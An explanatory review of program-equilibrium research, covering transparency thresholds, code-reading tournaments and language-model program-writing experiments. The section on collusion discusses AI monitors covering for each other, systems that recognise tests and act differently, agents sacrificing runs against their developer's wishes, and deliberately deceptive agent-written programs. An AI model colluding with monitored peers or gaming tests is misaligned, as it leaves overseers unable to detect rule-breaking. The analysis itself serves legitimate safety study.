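The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparatory stage but quickly became less cooperative. That stage had also used only copies and random networks as opponents, which are easier to tell apart than a cooperative opponent and a trained defector. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues warn that networks prepared this way may cooperate with opponents that are too unlike them.

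LOLA, the method that takes an opponent's learning into account, could also lead to cooperation in this game, though less reliably. In earlier experiments by Hutter, LOLA led programs built like the ε-grounded FairBot to cooperate where ordinary learning failed.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) develops a related theory from the behaviour of language models. It defines an equilibrium for players with a given degree of similarity, b. When b = 0, this is the Nash equilibrium. In some games, full cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2 or 2/3.

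### Deviations that nobody can detect

In the threshold example, a player can't defect more often without looking less similar. This would no longer hold if the similarity number measured only whether two agents run on the same AI model, because a player could then instruct its agent to defect without changing the number. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, two such agents would be completely similar only if they also had the same numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions.

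Duclaux and colleagues formalize this weakness as a theorem. In their model, a program receives a belief about its opponent, in the form of a list of possible programs with a probability for each. The belief depends on which program the opponent submitted. It gives probability 1 to that program if transparency is full, and is the same whatever the opponent submitted if there is no transparency.

A player has undetectable deviations if it can always switch to another program that takes whatever action the player wants without changing the opponent's belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, then without randomisation, program equilibria produce exactly the same outcomes as the base game's equilibria. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

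Suppose, for contradiction, that two programs are in equilibrium but player 1 could do better with another action against what player 2's program does. Player 1 can switch to a program that takes this action and looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it acts as before, and player 1 gains. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

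Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing an AI system from outside. If the testers check how a program behaves on certain inputs, its author can make it behave differently on all the others. The tests deter this only if the program can't distinguish them from real use. Some AI systems appear able to recognise when they are being tested, so this condition may not hold in practice.

### Eight programs with full access

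The theorem describes when partial information is useless, but not how much information is enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues study this with eight programs, starting from full access. They use the payoffs of this Prisoner's Dilemma and proof limits large enough for the bounded Löb theorem to apply. Their computer-checked proofs supply the outcomes. Each row shows one program's actions against all eight:

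| | Cooperate-Bot | Defect-Bot | TitForTat-Bot | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **DefectBot** | D | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **TitForTatBot** | C | D | C | D | C | D | C | C |
| **DBot** | D | C | C | D | C | C | C | C |
| **OBot** | C | D | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| **EBot** | D | D | C | D | C | C | C | C |
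| **DUPOC** | C | D | C | D* | D | D* | C | D |
| **CUPOD** | C | D | C | C | D | C | C | D |

The two starred actions depend on the bounded consistency problem. The table is based on the assumption that DUPOC has no short enough proof that DBot and EBot cooperate. If it has such a proof, it cooperates with them.

TitForTatBot plays the move that its opponent plays against CooperateBot. DBot defects against programs that cooperate with DefectBot and cooperates with all others, including DefectBot. OBot cooperates only with CooperateBot.

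If both players choose from these eight programs, possibly at random, the equilibria fall into three groups:

- **Full cooperation.** Both players submit DUPOC, alone or mixed with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Each gets 2.
- **Partial cooperation.** Both players submit CooperateBot with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. They both cooperate in 11 of 18 games, and each gets 1.5 on average.
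- **Full defection.** Both players submit DefectBot, alone or mixed with OBot. Each gets 0.

In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit DUPOC with probability at least 1/9, and DUPOC is the only program that all these equilibria require. The other two cooperators, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, can each be exploited. DefectBot gets 3 from CooperateBot and nothing from TitForTatBot or DUPOC, so a player gains by switching to it if CooperateBot's probability exceeds 2/3. OBot gets 2 from CooperateBot, 3 from TitForTatBot and 0 from DUPOC. If CooperateBot's probability is 2/3, OBot's expected payoff is 4/3 plus three times TitForTatBot's probability, which exceeds the cooperative payoff of 2 when TitForTatBot's probability is above 2/9. DUPOC's probability must therefore be at least the remaining 1/9.

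The result therefore depends on the list including OBot, the only one of the eight programs that can exploit TitForTatBot. Without OBot, two players who always submit TitForTatBot would be in equilibrium and wouldn't need DUPOC.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which a program's share grows when it earns more than average. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. DUPOC survived in every run with a share of at least 15%, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both also survived in 955 runs.

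These results held up fairly well when the set-up changed. Removing CUPOD made no difference. Adding two programs, each written to defect against one particular opponent, lowered the share of fully cooperative runs to 97.5%. One of the two gives DefectBot a payoff of 3 but defects against DUPOC, so DUPOC has trouble spreading where defectors dominate. When CIMCIC and its mirror image joined these ten, every run again reached full cooperation. With the original eight programs and the opposite assumption about the starred actions, 95.9% of runs reached full cooperation.

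However, these simulations don't penalise programs for searching for proofs. Even a small penalty would favour CooperateBot over DUPOC once the exploiters have disappeared, and could start a cycle like the one in the earlier simulations with four programs.

### Cooperation at lower transparency

For partial transparency, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a caution level α. The program cooperates if the probability that it faces an opponent it would cooperate with under full access is at least α. Suppose DUPOC with α = 0.8 receives a belief of 50% DUPOC, 35% CooperateBot and 15% DefectBot. It would cooperate with either of the first two, and their combined probability is 85%, so it cooperates. If the opponent turns out to be DefectBot, DUPOC gets -1, so it is no longer unexploitable when it has only partial information.

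The beliefs give more weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measure resemblance by how many of the eight opponents two programs treat alike and by how similar their code is. They define transparency, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. At 0.5, a program is on average about as uncertain as if it were guessing among three equally likely opponents instead of eight.

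Full cooperation appears suddenly as transparency rises. With beliefs based on behaviour and α = 0.8, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium exists, and every simulated population reaches it. More cautious programs need more transparency:

| Caution level α | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
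| Lowest transparency with full cooperation | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |

Beliefs based on code show the same pattern, with a lower threshold of 0.07 at α = 0.5. At α = 1, both kinds of belief require full transparency. Anything less leaves some probability on every program, including DefectBot, so a program that requires certainty never cooperates unless it is CooperateBot.

Below the threshold, populations normally end in mutual defection, but in three narrow ranges of low transparency they cycle without settling. These cycles occur only with beliefs based on behaviour. If DUPOC does find the proofs about DBot and EBot, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but no single threshold separates it from defection. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Duclaux and colleagues do not prove that more transparency always helps, because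 raising transparency changes every program's inputs at once, and some programs may respond by defecting.

### When cooperation is collusion

Duclaux and colleagues treat mutual cooperation as a danger, whereas most research on program games treats it as the good outcome. Several methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system checking another. In debate, for example, two systems argue against each other, and in some forms of oversight one model monitors another's work. These methods fail if the systems cover for each other.

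Suppose two AI agents have each broken a rule, and each can report the other. An agent that reports gains 1, and the other agent loses 3. If both stay silent, each gets 2 more than if both report. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma used throughout, with silence as cooperation. Two DUPOCs would both stay silent, so the people in charge would not learn that either agent had broken a rule.

Duclaux and colleagues mention the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which looked irrational for each agent. The incident shows that AI agents can make sacrifices for each other against their developer's wishes, but not that these agents did so because they could predict each other, an explanation that Duclaux and colleagues don't test.

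Their experiments make the warning plausible but can't measure the danger. The main weakness is that players must choose from a fixed list, so nobody can submit a program that is almost identical to DUPOC but defects against it. According to the theorem on undetectable deviations, such imitators are what would undermine cooperation. With many of them on the list, cooperation would probably need much more transparency. The two added programs that target particular opponents test something similar, but only with full access.

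The thresholds also have no obvious meaning outside the list. A transparency of 0.48 measures how well a program can identify its opponent among eight known candidates, but nobody can list all the AI agents that a monitor might face. The model also doesn't let players choose how cautious to be.

Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy programs differ greatly from language models, but they expect language models to show the same effect. Research that helps people understand what happens inside a network might worsen the problem, since one AI agent could use the same tools to predict another.

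Despite the objection, transparency between AI systems can be good, depending on whom the resulting cooperation harms. In the war example, Country 2 needs transparency to avoid a war, and the agreement harms nobody else. A developer could let its AI system show its code to a foreign negotiating partner, but prevent each of two systems that monitor each other from finding out whether the other has instructions to report.

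## Contests between programs written by people and by language models

Duclaux and colleagues let players choose from eight prepared programs. In an open contest, players can submit any program they can write, and each program has to choose its move within seconds. Readers of LessWrong held such a contest in 2013, and in 2025 two groups of researchers had language models write the programs.

### The LessWrong tournament of 2013

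Alex Mennen invited LessWrong readers to submit programs written in the programming language Scheme to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program played every other program once, receiving its opponent's code and having ten seconds to choose. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff of a cooperator, while its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

Alex Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists 21 entries. The three highest scorers ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. Margaret Sy's winning program defected about 80% of the time, and the next two were equally likely to cooperate or defect.

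Luck explains much of this result. Three people submitted CooperateBot, and their identical programs scored 24, 26 and 28 because they met the random programs on better or worse occasions. One reader then ran the whole tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores:

| Entry | What it did | Score in the tournament | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
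| selbram | Was meant to copy its opponent, but defected every time in the tournament | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected about 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Chose at random | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Chose at random | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |
| SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot | Looked for certain words in its opponent's code | 20 | 24.2 |

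The two programs that did best on average nearly always defected. Quinn's program cooperated with CooperateBots to trick opponents that tested it by running it against one. It defected against every other program, after waiting nine seconds. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and lose the point it could have had from mutual defection, while Quinn's program still got one point.

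Selbram had expected many programs to run their opponents' code and copy the resulting move, and hoped to cooperate with them. But nearly all the programs that cooperated with selbram's would also have cooperated with DefectBot, so a program could defect against them without losing their cooperation.

Simulation often failed. The entrant nshepperd wrote a variation on PrudentBot that ran its opponent instead of searching for proofs, but it crashed whenever the opponent also contained an instruction to run code. Simulation also failed against random opponents, because an opponent that cooperates half the time at random may make a different move in the real game than in the simulation. The tournament awarded 3 points for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Against this opponent, a program that copies the simulated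 move averages 1.5 points, while one that always defects averages 2.

One reader's notes mention a "mimicbot with small epsilon", apparently the design that Oesterheld published five years later as the ε-grounded FairBot. Such a program reliably cooperates with others of the same design, but it rarely meets one when few are entered.

### 240 characters of JavaScript

A later contest took place on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* limited entries to 240 characters of JavaScript. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, and each program received its opponent's code, the record of their earlier games and a function for running any code. Both programs scored 2 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other scored 0.

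The organiser, Isaac King, received 62 programs and disqualified 20, mostly for errors or for interfering with the tournament's own variables. If the remaining 42 had always cooperated, each would have scored 84. Only the winning program, by a player called Multicore, scored higher, with 85. Tit for tat came tenth with 66, DefectBot 26th with 57, and CooperateBot last with 42.

The winning program works roughly like this:

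```
Multicore's program(opponent):
    if opponent is my own copy: cooperate
    simulate opponent's next three moves,
        supposing that I defect in the first two games
    if the moves are cooperate, defect, defect:
        play tit for tat
    otherwise:
        defect
```

The program thus cooperates only with opponents that are willing to cooperate and would punish defection. It exploits CooperateBot, which would cooperate three times, and defects against DefectBot. Filan and Oesterheld had trouble saying what it would mean to simulate an opponent's response to "a version of me that defects" in a single game. In this contest the record of past games is a separate input, so Multicore's program can give its opponent an invented record in which Multicore's program has defected.

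It also avoids the endless chain of simulations that stopped Copycat. The simulated opponent receives the code of tit for tat instead of the winner's real code, so it never runs the winner in turn. Some entries tried to recognise simulations so that they could behave differently in them. Multicore rebuilt King's code for running programs because the function King provided left traces that an opponent could detect.

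Three programs that relied on crude checks of the opponent's code would have scored higher by always defecting. One cooperated if the code contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate, and scored 55. Another cooperated with any code longer than 15 characters and scored 50. The third refused to cooperate with code that contained "Math", a sign of random choice, and scored 48.

More specific knowledge of the opponents helped more. The program in second place, with 80 points, contained prepared responses to particular opponents. Its author could write these because most submissions were public, and their code could be read on the website before the deadline. The program could do little against opponents its author had never seen.

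The betting also distorted the mix of programs entered. A player called roma submitted three programs that happened to help Multicore's, and explained that a player could profit by choosing a good program, raising its chances and betting on it. Multicore calculated that the top five programs would have finished in the same order without such help.

### Testing whether language models can predict a program

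A language model that writes programs for these games first has to understand its opponent's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model had to predict whether a program would cooperate in all ten rounds against CooperateBot. In one version, the researchers removed all comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, so that a model could not recognise a famous strategy by its name.

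The table shows the share of correct answers. By default, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini work through a problem before answering, and the researchers prompted the other models to do so.

| Model | Release | Original code | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 80.1% | 72.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | September 2024 | 75.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | September 2024 | 83.8% | 78.8% |
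| Qwen 2.5 Coder (32B) | November 2024 | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024, updated March 2025 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 2025 | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | April 2025 | 82.2% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | April 2025 | 83.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 86.7% | 83.0% |

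By October 2026 all of these models were more than a year old, and their developers had released much stronger ones. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

Accuracy depended heavily on working through the problem before answering. Mistral Small got only 40.2% right on the original code when it had to answer at once. All the models were less accurate on programs that act partly at random. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't report how many of the 239 programs cooperate throughout, so it's unclear what a model would score by always giving the same answer. The test is also much easier than a program game, because CooperateBot doesn't react to anything. Predicting a program that reads one's own code would require working out the result of its analysis of that code.

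### Ten rounds of rewriting

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs for two games. One was a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The other game was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid where one red and one blue coin appear. A player earns 1 point for taking either coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone.

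Each pair of agents went through the following steps ten times:

1. Each agent sees the other's previous program and the results so far, then describes a new strategy in plain English.
2. The model turns each description into a Python program.
3. The two programs play the game. Each receives the other's current code and may use it to choose its moves.

An agent therefore writes its program in response to its opponent's old code, but the program itself can respond to the new code. The agents differed only in their instructions. One type had to maximise its score, a second had to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and a third could mislead its opponent where this helped. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times and measured how complicated the programs were and how much they used the opponent's code. GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, classified each change of strategy.

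All three types generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost only a few points to the others. Being allowed to deceive helped little. According to GPT-4o, the deceptive agents tried most often to exploit a weakness in the opponent's last program, and only they often used feints (code designed mainly to mislead). The cooperative agents mostly defended themselves and sometimes copied parts of the opponent's program.

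In both games, the programs used the opponent's code most in the first of the ten rounds of writing, when the agents had no earlier program to study. In later rounds, the programs largely stopped reading it. The agents still adapted to each other when they rewrote their programs. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later strategies to be independent of the opponent's last program. The programs themselves, however, responded mainly to moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat.

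This cooperation survives any harmless change to the code because the programs hardly look at each other's code. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about program equilibrium. Two plain tit-for-tat programs get 30 points each over ten rounds. If one player instead submits a program that defects only in the last round, that program gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, and the other has no round left to respond. The agents knew the number of rounds, so each could have made this change. A program that reads its opponent's code could detect the planned defection and defect as well, but the agents had mostly given up reading code by then.

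Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner nevertheless say the agents reach "approximate program equilibria". They base this on a population calculation like Duclaux and colleagues', but with the three types of agent competing instead of eight programs. In the Coin Game, the agents told simply to maximise their score took over from every starting point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, now with 50 rounds, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. The calculation compares only these three types, so it doesn't test whether a player could gain by submitting some other program.

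### A deceptive program for the Coin Game

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one program in full. A deceptive agent wrote it for the blue player, in the ninth round of writing, against an agent told only to maximise its score. The agent's plan notes that the red player follows a simple fixed rule and can be predicted. The program has five parts:

1. The first function counts the steps between two squares on a board of three by three squares, whose opposite edges join.
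2. The second guesses which coin the red player will head for, using a version of that player's rule from the previous round.
3. The third finds the move that brings a player closest to a given square.
4. The fourth gives each player 1 point for taking its own coin and 2 for taking the other's, and subtracts red's points from blue's.
5. The main loop tries every move available to blue, predicts red's reply, and picks the move with the highest result.

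The researchers compare this with simulating the opponent, but the program receives the red player's current code and never uses it. If the red player's agent had changed its rule for the ninth round, the prediction would have been out of date.

The prediction is wrong even for the old rule. Under the plan, the red player goes for the red coin unless the blue one is at least two steps closer. No two squares on this board are more than two steps apart, so that can happen only if red is already standing on the blue coin. In practice, red always goes for the red coin. But the program passes the two coins to the second function in the wrong order, so it predicts that red will always go for the blue coin. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner don't mention this mistake.

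The scoring doesn't match the agent's instructions either. Blue earns 1 point from either coin, so an agent maximising only its own score should take whichever is easier to reach. The program maximises blue's lead, so it picks the red coin when both are equally close, which hurts the opponent without earning blue any more on that move.

The agent clearly intended to deceive, but most of the deception was also missing from the finished program. The plan called for a decoy function that looks like a simple rule, and for comments describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The program contains neither, and anyone who reads the main loop can see that it looks one step ahead.

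### Programs that look for a similar opponent

Another experiment by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner is closer to the case where an extra space makes two CliqueBots defect against each other. They told two copies of DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version), working separately, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. The programs had to compare code with simple tools such as keyword searches. Each pair of programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

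Over ten pairs, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5%). After rounds in which both had cooperated, they cooperated in 305 of 306 moves. Of the 58 defections, 57 came in the first round or after a round in which at least one program had defected.

Two programs can evidently cooperate without identical code, but it isn't clear that they did so because their code was similar. The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit for tat if the comparison was inconclusive. Two tit-for-tat programs would always cooperate with each other without comparing code. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to include cooperative opponents with very different code and defectors with similar code.

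The suggested checks would also be easy to fool. One was to count how often the words "COOPERATE" and "DEFECT" appear in the opponent's code. A defector could repeat "COOPERATE" in a line that does nothing, much as Quinn's program behaved well when it met a CooperateBot. This trick wouldn't fool FairBot or the ε-grounded FairBot, because they respond to what the opponent does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no program that searched for a proof or ran its opponent's code, so their experiments don't test either design.

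### A language model as interpreter

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (December 2025) addresses the problem that one neural network can hardly read another's weights. It represents each agent's behaviour as ordinary code and has a language model read it. An interpreter carries out a program's instructions exactly. The language model is an approximate interpreter because it infers from the code what the opponent will probably do. It then writes a program in response.

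The training loop improves one agent's program at a time:

1. Keep agent 2's program fixed and show its code to agent 1's language model.
2. The model writes a program for agent 1.
3. Run the program to check for errors, then play several games against agent 2.
4. Return any error messages, the moves and the rewards to the model as text. A second procedure uses this feedback to revise the model's prompt, and the model tries again.
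5. After a set number of attempts, keep agent 1's program fixed and improve agent 2's in the same way.

After several turns, the method returns whichever pair of programs earned the highest total reward. The researchers used o4-mini throughout.

Three of the four tasks were small games in which both players always get the same payoff. The hardest of these, the Climbing Game, pays each player as follows:

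| | Player 2: action 0 | Player 2: action 1 | Player 2: action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: action 0** | 11 | -30 | 0 |
| **Player 1: action 1** | -30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Player 1: action 2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

A learner that tries actions at random will tend to avoid action 0. Against an opponent that picks each action equally often, action 0 averages about -6.3 and action 2 about 3.7. The language models found the best outcome immediately, for a total of 22, and solved the other two small games within one update.

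In the fourth task, two agents had to collect food on a five-by-five grid, and each item required both of them at once. Some games came close to the best total reward seen, about 0.554, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later stages, and some programs didn't run. The method returned the pair of programs from the 16th step. The printed programs choose a target partly by tracking which food the partner has recently moved towards.

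The language model reads the partner's code beforehand, but these programs never receive it when they run. In the Climbing Game, both final programs play action 0 every time. One contains the comment "Please keep playing 0", which is addressed to the other agent's language model because the other program can't read it.

That is enough when both players have the same goal, because neither can gain by changing its action. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the same loop should end in mutual defection, because DefectBot is the best response to any program that can't read its opponent's code.

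Letting the programs read code would only partly solve the problem. Suppose both agents began with the ε-grounded FairBot. No other program would score higher against it, but CooperateBot would also score 2, and a language model asked for a best response might well return CooperateBot because it is simpler. On the next turn, the other agent's best response would be DefectBot. To sustain cooperation, the method would need to favor programs that punish defection, even while neither agent is defecting.
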